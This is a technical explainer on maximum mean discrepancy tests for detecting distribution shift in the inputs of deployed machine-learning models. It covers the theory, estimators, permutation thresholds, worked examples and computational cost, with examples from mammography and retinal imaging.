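# Maximum mean discrepancy tests for detecting shifts in high-dimensional inputs: how they work, what they cost and when they lose power

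## Checking a model's inputs without labels

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test checks whether two sets of data could have come from the same source. Engineers use it to monitor machine-learning models after deployment. They compare a window of the latest inputs with a reference sample, which contains inputs known to come from the conditions the model was built for. If the two differ by more than chance would explain, the model may be working on data unlike those on which its developers measured its accuracy. The test does not require labels (the correct answers used to score a model's predictions), which is useful because labels often arrive late or never.

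*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a Google system that reads mammograms from UK breast-cancer screening and picks out women for recall, meaning a further examination. The system recalled 6.3% of women in 77,840 cases from an older Hologic X-ray machine and 10.9% in 4,692 cases from a newer Hologic machine. A higher recall rate could mean more cancers found or more false alarms, and only later diagnoses can show which. The researchers followed the women for up to 39 months, because UK screening takes place every three years and a missed tumour may not be found until the next visit.

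People running a live system can't wait that long. The same team later ran the system silently alongside human readers at 12 London sites. After about two weeks, it was recalling 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The team had no diagnoses, so it relied mainly on the recall rate when it changed the system's decision threshold. It attributed the mismatch to several causes, including newer machines, stricter human readers and a different mix of cases.

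A change of scanner can make a model's classifications worse at a fixed threshold, even if the model still ranks images well. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) tested a cancer classifier on images from an IMS Giotto scanner, using a threshold set on images from a Hologic scanner. Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) was 0.295. Realigning the model's scores with those from the original scanner, which required no labels, raised the index to 0.651. On Siemens and GE scanners, the realignment left the index almost unchanged, although the balance between missed cancers and false suspicions had still shifted.

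In other industries, the labels may never arrive. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) describes online retail, where feedback depends on sparse events such as a customer's return notice. The model keeps making predictions in the meantime. A conventional program that receives a value of the wrong type usually stops or prints a warning, but a classifier that receives an image from a faulty camera still returns a class. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) calls this failing silently and examines statistical tests on the inputs as a way to provide the missing warning.

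### Which shifts show in the inputs

Distribution shift, or drift, is a change in the probability distribution of the inputs, x. Many authors also use the term for changes in the labels, y, that go with those inputs, and this difference determines what an unlabelled test can detect. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) distinguishes covariate shift, label shift and concept drift by what changes and what stays fixed.

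In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the relation between input and label, p(y|x), stays the same. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) lists new scanners, new imaging protocols and a different patient population as causes, and *MAGDiff* (Arnal, Hensel and colleagues, 2024) adds deteriorating cameras and sensors. Given enough data, a test on inputs alone can detect covariate shift directly. A new scanner may not strictly count as covariate shift, since the same pixel pattern can mean something different on a different machine, but this hardly matters for detection because the inputs have changed either way.

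Label shift is a change in the class proportions, p(y), while each class goes on producing the same kind of input. In medicine it often goes by the name of prevalence shift. Its effect on the inputs is indirect, and a short calculation gives the size. Suppose there are two classes and a share π of cases belongs to class 1. Then

p(x) = π p(x|1) + (1 − π) p(x|0),

and if the share moves to π′, the input distribution changes by

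(π′ − π) [p(x|1) − p(x|0)].

The change in the inputs is thus the change in the proportion multiplied by the difference between the classes. If the classes produce similar inputs, or if the proportion changes little, there is almost no change for a test on inputs to detect. About 1.7% of the women in the retrospective study by Kelly and colleagues had cancer. Doubling that proportion would move at most 1.7% of the probability in the distribution of images, however different cancerous images look from healthy ones.

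A test on inputs cannot detect concept drift, which is a change in p(y|x) while p(x) stays fixed. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of all cats becoming "dogs" overnight and all dogs becoming "cats". Every label is now wrong, but the photographs are the same as before, so no calculation on them can reveal the change.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested a monitor on ten datasets under both label shift and concept drift. The monitor briefly retrains part of a model for tabular data and measures the resulting error on a small set of known cases. It is not an MMD test, but like one it uses no labels from the incoming batch. They scored it by the probability that it ranks a shifted batch as more suspicious than an unshifted one, so 0.5 is chance. They simulated concept drift by permuting the class labels and leaving the inputs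 alone. The model's accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points, but on nine of the ten datasets the monitor's score stayed within 0.03 of its value with no shift. On the other, a forest-cover dataset, the score rose from 0.57 to 0.79 because the sampling procedure had slightly altered the inputs as a side effect.

When they changed the class proportions instead, the monitor scored between 0.92 and 1.00 on seven datasets. It scored near chance on the bank-marketing and hospital-readmission datasets, where the classes' inputs overlap heavily, as the formula above would predict. They used only two random seeds per dataset, so the exact scores are not very reliable. No experiment is needed to show that the monitor fails on concept drift.

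Inputs can also shift without harming the model. On one dataset of personal incomes in the same benchmark, accuracy rose from 82.0% to 91.4% on the shifted data. Rabanser and colleagues observe that distributions shift constantly in practice and that many of the changes are benign. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) likewise criticizes input monitoring in general because detecting a shift does not show how it affects the model. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, and sometimes to pay for labels, before retraining or withdrawing the model.

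### The two-sample problem

Statisticians call the underlying task the two-sample problem. A reference sample x₁, …, xₙ comes from a distribution P, and a recent sample x′₁, …, x′ₙ comes from a distribution Q. Nobody knows P or Q. From the samples alone, a two-sample test decides between

H₀: P = Q (no change) and H₁: P ≠ Q (some change).

The alternative H₁ covers any change in the input distribution, whether it comes from darker images, a missing class or a broken sensor. This suits monitoring, where the operator rarely knows in advance what will go wrong.

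*Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) describes the procedure in four steps. The operator chooses a significance level α, commonly 0.05, and computes a test statistic, a number that tends to be larger when the samples differ more. The operator then computes the p-value, the probability of a statistic at least that large if H₀ is true. If the p-value is below α, the test rejects H₀ and reports a shift.

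A test's false alarm rate, or size, is the probability that it reports a shift when there is none, and its power is the probability that it reports a shift when there is one. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) states the usual requirement that the false alarm rate not exceed α, whatever distribution the two samples share. At α = 0.05, an operator should expect up to one false alarm in twenty windows when nothing has changed, and a monitor that repeats the test every hour needs further precautions.

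The operator chooses α directly, but power depends on the size and kind of the shift, the test, and the sample size n. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, measured how often a test built on a trained classifier detected a shift in the quality of retinal photographs. It detected the shift 14% of the time with 10 images per sample, 47% with 50, 81% with 100, and 100% with 500. Getting no alarm from 10 images is therefore very little evidence that no such shift has occurred.

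The p-value calculation assumes that P and Q are the same, so a p-value of 0.03 does not mean there is a 3% chance that they are. With enough data, even a trivial difference between P and Q produces a very small p-value, so a very small p-value does not imply a large shift.

### Whole samples and single inputs

A two-sample test gives one result for a whole window of inputs, while outlier detection, also known as out-of-distribution detection, assesses each input separately by how unusual it would be under reference conditions. The two methods can disagree. Suppose half the images in a reference sample came from camera A and half from camera B, and the clinic then retires camera A. Each new image resembles thousands in the reference sample, so an outlier detector should not flag it. But the mixture has changed, and if the model does worse on camera B, its overall accuracy will drop.

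Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images*, call this a subgroup shift and argue that outlier detection cannot find it because no single image is atypical. Such shifts can matter to patients. In the 2024 retinal study, the model's sensitivity to disease that needed referral ranged from 0.50 to 0.79 across ethnic groups, so the same model could perform quite differently in a clinic serving a different population.

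Outlier scores are better than two-sample tests at catching a single bad input. One corrupted image among 500 barely changes a two-sample statistic, and Rabanser and colleagues say that their method cannot decide whether a given input is in or out of distribution. Two-sample tests also have to wait for a window of inputs to fill. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) compares the two approaches on aerial photographs, using a second dataset on which the classifier's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. Six outlier scores separated old images from new ones only moderately, with a ranking probability between 0.71 and 0.77, but most took under a millisecond per image. Tests on windows of 16, 32 and 64 images generally detected the shift more often as the window grew, but the reported detection rate counts only shifted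 windows, so it does not measure false alarms.

### Features that change together

The simplest two-sample tests compare one feature at a time. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, finds the largest gap between a feature's cumulative distributions in the two samples. An operator can test each of an input's d features this way, but must then correct for running d tests. With 100 independent features, each tested at 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is above 99%. The usual method is the Bonferroni correction, which reports a shift only if some feature's p-value falls below α/d. This keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below α, but makes the threshold stricter for every feature.

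Testing each column separately has a more serious defect, which no choice of threshold can fix. A table of customers might have one column for income and one for spending, both scaled to a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. If a database fault then matches each customer's income with some other customer's spending, the correlation falls to 0, but each column still contains the same values. A test on either column compares two samples from the same distribution, so it raises an alarm no more often than its false alarm rate, even with a million extra rows.

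The fault is obvious when the columns are examined together. The difference between income and spending has variance 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation, so the fault raises the variance from 0.2 to 2. Before the fault, a customer with income 1.5 above the mean and spending 1.5 below it lay 6.7 standard deviations from the typical difference, so a model trained on the old table saw almost no such customers. After the fault, the same customer lies 2.1 standard deviations out, and such customers appear regularly.

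Adding a test for every pair of features would catch this fault, but it would not work well in general. A small image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 coordinates and 306,936 pairs, and three features can depend on one another even when every pair among them is independent. A joint test compares the complete inputs instead. The MMD test does this with a kernel, a function that scores the similarity between two inputs. With a suitable kernel, the true discrepancy is larger than zero whenever P and Q differ. A finite sample may be too small to reveal the difference, and Arnal and colleagues caution that joint tests do not necessarily do better in practice than feature-by-feature ones.

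Real inputs have far more than two columns. The mammography system accepted only images of at least 3,000 by 2,000 pixels, or six million coordinates each. In the retinal study, the researchers had to shrink their images from 512 by 512 pixels to 96 by 96 to fit a kernel-based test in memory. Rabanser and colleagues report that such tests scale badly with the size of the dataset and also lose power as dimension grows. Anyone monitoring inputs this large therefore needs to know how the amount of computation changes as inputs gain coordinates, and how much power the test keeps if the sample size stays fixed.

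## How the MMD test turns two samples into a decision

The MMD test reduces two samples to one number, however many coordinates each input has. It then checks whether that number is larger than the values usually obtained by randomly shuffling inputs between the samples. Gretton and colleagues introduced the test in 2006, and *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) sets out the full theory.

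### Kernel and mean embedding

The test starts from a kernel, usually the Gaussian kernel

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2γ²)),

where ‖x − y‖ is the straight-line distance between two inputs and γ, the bandwidth, sets the distance scale. Identical inputs score 1. Inputs a distance γ apart score 0.61, and by 3γ the score has fallen to 0.01.

Fixing one input of the kernel at x leaves a function of the other input, k(x, ·), which is a smooth bump centred on x. Statisticians call this function the feature of x. The features belong to a space of functions, the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which has lengths and angles like ordinary space but usually has infinitely many dimensions. The inner product of the features of x and y is k(x, y). Since k(x, x) = 1, every feature has length 1.

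The mean embedding of a distribution P, written μ_P, is the average feature of an input drawn from P. Its height at a point t is the average similarity between t and a random input. Each distribution becomes a single point in the function space, and the maximum mean discrepancy is the distance between two such points:

MMD(P, Q) = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖.

The MMD test can also be applied to data other than lists of numbers. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) notes that mean embeddings can represent distributions over arbitrary spaces, and Gretton and colleagues ran the test on graphs.

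### The largest difference in averages

The name comes from another definition, which gives the same number. Choose a function f, average it over inputs from P, average it over inputs from Q, and subtract. MMD is the largest difference that any function in a permitted class can reach:

MMD(P, Q) = max over ‖f‖ ≤ 1 of [average of f under P − average of f under Q].

The permitted functions are those of length at most 1 in the function space. With a Gaussian kernel, such a function stays between −1 and 1, and its slope never exceeds 1/γ. Without a limit on the slope, a function could equal 1 at every reference input and −1 at every recent input, so any two samples with no values in common would look as different as possible. The class must be restricted enough for a finite sample to give a usable estimate, while still containing enough functions that only equal distributions score zero.

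The two definitions agree because the average of f under P is the inner product of f with μ_P, and likewise for Q. The difference between the averages is therefore the inner product of f with μ_P − μ_Q. Among functions of length 1, this inner product is largest when f points in the same direction as μ_P − μ_Q, and its value is then the length of μ_P − μ_Q.

Gretton and colleagues call the maximizing function the witness function. It is positive where inputs from P are more concentrated and negative where inputs from Q are. They plotted it with P as a normal distribution and Q as a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails, so the witness function was negative at the centre and in the tails and positive in between. After an alarm, an operator can evaluate the witness function on the recent inputs to find the ones that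 contributed most.

### Three averages of pairwise similarities

Computing MMD does not require handling infinite-dimensional vectors. Expanding the squared length of μ_P − μ_Q leaves only inner products of features, which are kernel values:

MMD² = A + B − 2C.

A is the average similarity between two independent inputs from P, B is the same average for Q, and C is the average similarity between an input from P and one from Q. If P and Q are equal, the three averages are equal and MMD² is zero.

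Whether a zero MMD implies P = Q depends on the kernel. Kernels for which it does are called characteristic. *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation* (Cribeiro-Ramallo, Kalinke and Szabó, 2026) states that MMD with such a kernel is a metric, a true distance between distributions. *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures* (Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues, 2009) works through some kernels that are not characteristic. With the dot product, k(x, y) = x·y, MMD is the distance between the two means. With (1 + x·y)², it also detects differences in variances and correlations, but no others.

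In the customer table, a database fault cut the correlation from 0.9 to 0 and left each column unchanged. The dot-product kernel gives MMD² = 0 for this change, so a test using it could not detect the fault with any amount of data. The kernel (1 + x·y)² gives 1.62. If the values are normally distributed, a Gaussian kernel with γ = 1 gives 0.051. This smaller value does not mean the Gaussian kernel is worse, because multiplying a kernel by a constant multiplies MMD² by the same constant, as *Bellman Contraction under MMD* points out.

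The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, but no kernel can guarantee detection from a finite sample. Gretton and colleagues give an example that defeats every two-sample test. P is a continuous distribution, and Q picks at random from a fixed set of n² inputs drawn from P. The two distributions differ, but n draws from Q have a more than 60% chance of containing no repeats, in which case they are indistinguishable from n draws from P.

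### The Fourier view

The characteristic function of P, φ_P(ω), is the average of exp(iω·x) over inputs x from P. It describes the distribution frequency by frequency, and two distributions with the same characteristic function are equal. For bounded, continuous kernels that depend only on the difference x − y, Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that

MMD² = ∫ |φ_P(ω) − φ_Q(ω)|² dΛ(ω),

where the kernel's Fourier transform determines the weight Λ. For the Gaussian kernel, Λ is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/γ in each coordinate. It gives some weight to every band of frequencies, so any difference between P and Q adds something to the total. The sinc kernel, by contrast, gives no weight to frequencies above a cutoff. It is not characteristic, because two distributions can differ only above the cutoff. Even the Gaussian kernel gives little weight to high frequencies, and distributions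 that differ only in fine detail can have an MMD very close to zero.

The MMD test compares two samples through their pairwise similarities, without estimating either density. For a Gaussian kernel, these similarities still give a quantity related to the densities: MMD is proportional to the root of the integrated squared difference between them after Gaussian noise of standard deviation γ/√2 has blurred both. Gretton and colleagues obtained good results with far more dimensions than samples, where they expected density estimates to do very poorly. They concluded that comparing two samples does not require solving the harder problem of density estimation.

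Energy distance, which statisticians developed separately, uses distances where MMD uses similarities. It is twice the average distance between an input from P and an input from Q, minus the average distance between two inputs from P, minus the average distance between two inputs from Q. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2012), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, proved that it equals 2 MMD² for the kernel

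k(x, y) = ½(‖x‖ + ‖y‖ − ‖x − y‖).

An energy-distance test is therefore an MMD test with a particular kernel. It has no bandwidth to choose, although the average distances must be finite. Sejdinovic and colleagues also found that other kernels from the same family can give more powerful tests.

### Estimating MMD from samples

With n inputs in each sample, sample averages take the place of A, B and C. The unbiased estimator leaves out the similarity of each input with itself:

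MMD²_u = [1/(n(n−1))] Σ_{i≠j} [k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + k(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ)] − (2/n²) Σ_{i,j} k(xᵢ, x′ⱼ).

The biased estimator keeps those terms:

MMD²_b = (1/n²) Σ_{i,j} [k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + k(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ) − 2k(xᵢ, x′ⱼ)].

Four points are enough to try this by hand. Let the reference sample be {0, 1}, the recent sample {2, 3}, and γ = 1. Points 1 apart have similarity 0.607, points 2 apart 0.135, and points 3 apart 0.011. Each sample contains a single pair, 1 apart, so both within-sample averages are 0.607. The four pairs that cross between the samples are 2, 3, 1 and 2 apart, with an average similarity of 0.222. The unbiased estimate is

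0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.222 ≈ 0.77.

Including each point's similarity of 1 with itself raises the within-sample averages to 0.803 and gives a biased estimate of 1.16. Its square root, 1.08, is the largest difference between the two samples' averages that a permitted function can reach on these points. The witness function reaches this difference, averaging 0.54 on {0, 1} and −0.54 on {2, 3}.

The biased estimate can't be negative, because it is the squared length of a vector. It exceeds the unbiased estimate by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) describes it as biased but consistent. The unbiased estimate can be negative, and when P = Q it must sometimes be negative to average zero.

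Software can also report a different value for the same data if it uses the shorter unbiased formula that Gretton and colleagues give for samples of equal size. This formula matches each reference input with one recent input and leaves out the similarity within each pair. On the four points, it gives 0.60 if it matches 0 with 2, and 0.94 if it matches 0 with 3.

### Choosing the bandwidth

As γ approaches zero, each input resembles only itself, and as γ grows without limit, all inputs become equally similar. At either extreme, the kernel values contain no information about how the samples differ. The median heuristic avoids both extremes by setting γ to the median distance between pairs of inputs in the pooled samples. For the points 0, 1, 2 and 3, the six distances are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, so γ is 1.5. This changes the unbiased estimate from 0.77 to 0.72.

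In *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*, Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017) could not find the origin of the median heuristic, and the earliest use they knew of dated from 2009. They halve the median of the squared distances and take the square root, but note that some authors skip the halving. Two programs that use the median heuristic can therefore set bandwidths that differ by a factor of √2. Garreau and colleagues also proved that the median converges as the sample size n grows, with an error of order 1/√n.

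The bandwidth also grows with the dimension. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*, a 2015 analysis of high-dimensional two-sample tests, shows that the heuristic sets γ² to roughly twice the variance of the inputs summed over all coordinates. For images of 784 pixels, each scaled to variance 1, γ is near 40. The heuristic is a default and is not designed to maximize power.

### An error bound without the dimension

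For a kernel with values between 0 and 1 and two samples of n inputs each, Gretton and colleagues prove that the biased estimate of MMD (the square root of MMD²_b) differs from the true value by more than 4/√n + ε with probability at most 2 exp(−nε²/4). Setting this bound to 5% shows that, with at least 95% probability, the error is at most 7.8/√n, which is 0.25 for 1,000 inputs per sample and 0.08 for 10,000.

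The dimension d does not appear in the bound because every feature vector has length 1, whatever the value of d. The average of n independent vectors of length 1 typically lies within about 1/√n of its expected value in a space of any dimension, including an infinite one.

The bound limits estimation error but does not guarantee equal power in every dimension. Power depends on how large the true MMD is compared with the sampling noise, and the MMD produced by a given shift can shrink as the input dimension grows. For example, an estimate accurate to within 0.08 is of little use for detecting a shift whose true MMD is 0.02.

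### Why the threshold is hard to calculate

To decide whether an estimate is large, the operator needs to know how large it would be if nothing had changed. One option is a threshold that works for every possible P. Gretton and colleagues prove that the false alarm rate is at most α if the test reports a shift only when the biased estimate of MMD exceeds

√(2/n) × [1 + √(2 ln(1/α))].

At α = 0.05 and n = 100, the threshold is 0.49, but sampling noise alone typically produces a value of 0.14 or less, so the test will miss many real shifts. With fewer than 12 inputs per sample, the threshold is higher than √2, which the estimate cannot exceed, so the test never reports a shift.

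A sharper threshold requires the null distribution, which is the distribution of the estimate when P = Q. The true embeddings are then equal, so any gap between the sample embeddings is sampling error. This error has a component along each of many perpendicular directions in the function space. Each component is a difference between two averages of n independent terms, so it is approximately normal by the central limit theorem. The squared length of the error is the sum of the squared components, and the square of a standard normal variable has a chi-squared distribution.

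The result is a weighted sum of chi-squared terms. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*, give it for large samples at a fixed dimension. With n inputs in each sample, it reads

(n/2) MMD²_u → λ₁(z₁² − 1) + λ₂(z₂² − 1) + …,

where the z's are independent standard normal variables and each λ is the variance of the features along one direction. Subtracting 1 centres each term on zero, which corresponds to leaving out the similarity of each input with itself.

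The weights depend on the kernel and on the unknown P, so there is no standard table of thresholds. Gretton and colleagues approximated the distribution by fitting a curve to its estimated moments. The formula also assumes that the dimension stays fixed while the sample grows. If both grow, Yan and Zhang obtain a normal distribution after rescaling.

### The permutation test

A permutation test sets the threshold from the data and needs neither the weights nor a large sample. It works as follows:

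1. Pool the 2n inputs and compute the kernel matrix, the table of similarities between all pairs.
2. Compute MMD² for the actual reference and recent samples.
3. Shuffle the labels "reference" and "recent" at random, keeping n of each, and compute MMD² again. Repeat this M times.
4. Count the shuffles whose MMD² is at least as large as the actual one, and compute p = (1 + count)/(1 + M).
5. Report a shift if p is no greater than α.

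Shuffling the labels does not change the similarities, so the program can reuse the kernel matrix for every shuffle. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* used 2,000 shuffles with the biased estimator. With samples of equal size and a Gaussian kernel, the unbiased estimator would give the same p-value, because both estimators rank the shuffles the same way.

The method relies on exchangeability, which means that reordering the pooled inputs leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent inputs from a single distribution are exchangeable. If P = Q, the actual split into reference and recent inputs is therefore as likely as any other split of the same values. Its MMD² is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it lands in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. This holds for any distribution, sample size, dimension or kernel. Ramdas, Barber and colleagues (2022), in *Permutation tests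 using arbitrary permutation distributions*, state the result for any test statistic chosen in advance.

For the four points, there are only three ways to form two pairs, so no random shuffling is necessary:

| Division of the points | Average similarity within each pair | Average similarity across pairs | Unbiased MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {2, 3} (actual) | 0.607 and 0.607 | 0.222 | 0.77 |
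| {0, 2} and {1, 3} | 0.135 and 0.135 | 0.458 | −0.64 |
| {0, 3} and {1, 2} | 0.011 and 0.607 | 0.371 | −0.12 |

The actual division has the largest MMD² of the three, so the p-value is 1/3. That is the smallest p-value possible with two inputs per sample, so the test can't reach the 5% level, even if the recent sample moves to {1000, 1001}. With three inputs per sample there are ten divisions, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.1. Getting below 0.05 takes at least four inputs per sample, which give 35 divisions and a smallest possible p-value of 0.029.

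The 1 in the formula for p counts the actual division, which is itself one of the possible orderings. Leaving it out can raise the false alarm rate. With M = 20, an operator who used count/M would report a shift whenever at most one shuffle matched or beat the actual value. Assuming no ties, this happens 9.5% of the time when nothing has changed, compared with 4.8% under the correct formula. With M = 19, the correct formula gives a false alarm rate of exactly 5%, also assuming no ties. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) states more generally that including the actual ordering makes the test exact for certain values of α.

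Restricting the shuffles can also produce too many false alarms. Ramdas and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this can happen, especially at small α, when a test uses only balanced shuffles, which exchange exactly half of each sample. In their example with four observations, the test uses the actual order and two rearrangements, and the p-value is 1/3 half the time even though the distribution hasn't changed. Sampling uniformly from all possible shuffles avoids the problem.

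Exchangeability can fail, for example when the inputs are consecutive video frames. Neighboring frames resemble one another, and shuffling breaks up that pattern, so the test may report a shift where there is only correlation over time. Using the median distance over the pooled inputs as the bandwidth preserves the guarantee, because that median is the same for every shuffle. If the operator instead computes the median from the reference sample alone and keeps it fixed while shuffling, the exact guarantee no longer applies, although the effect should be small when the reference sample is large.

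Alibi Detect, a drift-detection library, implements these steps for live systems. Seldon's *Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, the documentation page for this detector, lists the defaults as a Gaussian kernel and, in most versions, a bandwidth equal to the median distance. The operator can compute the bandwidth in advance from the reference data, which saves time on each new batch. The detector computes an unbiased estimate of MMD² and obtains a p-value by permutation. It returns 1 for drift or 0 for no drift, and can also return the p-value, the estimated MMD² and the MMD² threshold for flagging drift.

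## What the test computes, and where dimension enters

The MMD test uses the coordinates of the inputs only once, to compute the distances between them. Every later step works on a table of similarities whose size depends only on the number of inputs. How much dimension affects the running time therefore depends on the share of that time spent computing distances.

### Counting the steps

With n inputs in each sample, the pooled data contain 2n inputs, which form n(2n − 1) pairs, or about 2n². A Gaussian kernel needs the squared distance for each pair:

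‖x − y‖² = (x₁ − y₁)² + … + (x_d − y_d)².

The sum has d terms, so the distances take about 2n²d steps, counting one per coordinate. One exponential per pair then turns the distances into kernel values. The full kernel matrix holds 4n² numbers, or half that if the program stores each pair once.

For each shuffle in the permutation test, the program adds up the same 2n² stored values with new signs. If B now stands for the number of shuffles, they take about 2n²B steps, and the total is

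2n²d + 2n²B = 2n²(d + B).

With n = 1,000 and B = 1,000, there are 1,999,000 pairs. The table compares a short representation of 32 numbers, a 768-number vector of the kind many language models compute from text, and a 32-by-32-pixel colour image, which has 3,072 coordinates.

| Dimension d | Steps for distances | Steps for shuffles | Total | Share spent on distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.06 billion | 2.0 billion | 2.1 billion | 3% |
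| 768 | 1.5 billion | 2.0 billion | 3.5 billion | 43% |
| 3,072 | 6.1 billion | 2.0 billion | 8.1 billion | 75% |

The shuffles account for most of the work at 32 coordinates and the distances for most of it at 3,072. The two are equal at d = B. From the first row to the last, the inputs become 96 times longer but the total work only quadruples. Far beyond d = B, the work grows in proportion to d. For mammograms of six million coordinates, the distances would take 12 trillion steps, while the shuffles would still take 2 billion.

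These figures assume that the program stores the kernel matrix. Recalculating every distance after each shuffle would take about 6 trillion steps at d = 3,072, roughly 750 times as many. Chaibub Neto (2024), in *Computationally efficient permutation tests for the multivariate two-sample problem*, measured the benefit of storing the distances, using the closely related energy-distance test. With 200 inputs per sample and 200 shuffles, running time rose roughly linearly as the dimension went from 200 to 2,000. With the dimension fixed at 500, it rose roughly with the square of the sample size. The smallest dimension in the first experiment equalled the number of shuffles, so the experiment did not cover the range where the formula predicts that running time barely changes with dimension.

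### What "flat cost" means

The number of kernel evaluations, 2 million at n = 1,000, does not depend on the input dimension d. The kernel matrix takes 32 megabytes at eight bytes per number, and neither this memory nor the work for each shuffle depends on d. The bound on the estimation error does not contain d either.

For typical kernels, the time for each kernel evaluation grows linearly with the input dimension d, according to Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur (2025) in *Minimax Optimal Kernel Two-Sample Tests with Random Features*, so computing the statistic once takes time of order n²d. The memory needed for the inputs is also proportional to d. At eight bytes per coordinate, 2,000 of the small colour images occupy 49 megabytes, already more than the kernel matrix, and 2,000 mammograms would occupy 96 gigabytes.

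Total running time therefore stays nearly constant as d grows only if d is far below B and the sample size is fixed. Keeping the same power in a higher dimension can require more data.

Doubling n quadruples the work, whereas doubling d at most doubles it. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 inputs per sample raises the number of pairs to 200 million and the size of the kernel matrix to 3.2 gigabytes. At 100,000 per sample, the matrix would take 320 gigabytes. In *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features*, Choi and Kim (2024) timed a single calculation of MMD², without any shuffles, at 0.19 seconds with samples of 1,000 and 13.2 seconds with samples of 8,000, a 68-fold increase for eight times the data. In their tests at the retailer Trendyol, Pullu and colleagues limited the exact test to 3,000 rows from a table of 137.5 million.

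Cheaper tests replace one factor of n in n²(d + B) with something smaller, or remove B. None of them removes d.

### Using fewer pairs

Gretton and colleagues proposed a linear-time statistic along with the original test. It takes two reference inputs and two recent inputs at a time and computes

h = k(x₁, x₂) + k(x′₁, x′₂) − k(x₁, x′₂) − k(x₂, x′₁).

The next group uses x₃, x₄, x′₃ and x′₄, and so on through the data. The average of h over the n/2 groups is an unbiased estimate of MMD². Computing it takes only 2n kernel values, so the running time grows in proportion to nd. At n = 1,000, that means 2,000 kernel values instead of 2 million. The groups are independent, so their average is approximately normal and the operator can set a threshold without shuffling.

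The linear-time estimate is much noisier than the full estimate. When nothing has changed, its standard deviation is about √n times as large, or 32 times at n = 1,000. To match the noise level of the full test on 1,000 inputs per sample, the linear-time test needs about a million inputs per sample, a thousand times as many. It then computes about 2 million kernel values, as many as the full test, so it saves no computing at equal sensitivity.

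Block statistics reduce computation but add noise. The program splits each sample into blocks of b inputs, computes the full estimate within each block and averages the results. This takes on the order of nbd operations, and the noise is about √(n/b) times that of the full test. With n = 1,000 and b = 32, the program computes about 64,000 kernel values, and the noise is about 5.6 times that of the full test. Incomplete statistics generalize this method by averaging over any chosen subset of pairs.

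*Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues, 2015) found that, for distributions that differ in their means, power rises smoothly with computation, from linear-time statistics through block statistics to the full statistic. *A Scalable Nyström-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (Chatalic, Letizia and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that methods of this type need quadratic time to reach the best possible power. Reaching that power in less time requires a method that keeps all the inputs and approximates the kernel.

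### Random Fourier features

Random Fourier features replace the integral in the Fourier formula for MMD² with an average over D random frequencies. For a Gaussian kernel, the steps are:

1. Draw ω₁, …, ω_D from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/γ in each coordinate.
2. For every input x and every frequency, compute cos(ω_r·x) and sin(ω_r·x).
3. Average each cosine and each sine over the reference sample and over the recent sample. Let c_r and s_r be the differences between the two averages.
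4. Estimate MMD² as (1/D) Σ (c_r² + s_r²).

Each product ω_r·x takes d steps, so computing the features takes about 2nDd steps. Every shuffle reuses the features, so the total is of order nD(d + B). D replaces one factor of n, so there is no saving if D is as large as n. At n = 1,000 and d = 768, using D = 200 frequencies cuts the first stage from 1.5 billion steps to 0.3 billion.

Choi and Kim timed several of these statistics. Each figure is the time for one calculation, without shuffles. The data were one-dimensional, so the table shows the effect of sample size but not of dimension.

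| Statistic | 1,000 inputs per sample | 8,000 inputs per sample |
|---|---|---|
| Exact MMD² | 0.195 s | 13.2 s |
| Random features, D = 1,000 | 0.025 s | 0.193 s |
| Random features, D = 200 | 0.005 s | 0.037 s |
| Blocks of √n inputs | 0.005 s | 0.143 s |
| Linear-time | 0.0002 s | 0.0015 s |

### How many random features are enough

Choi and Kim prove that, for any fixed number of features D, the power stays barely above the false alarm rate for some pairs of different distributions, however much data the operator collects. This can happen because two different distributions can have characteristic functions that agree over a range of frequencies. If all D random frequencies are likely to fall in that range, the test will probably find no difference. If D grows without limit as n grows, however slowly, the power against any given shift tends to 1. Both results hold in every dimension.

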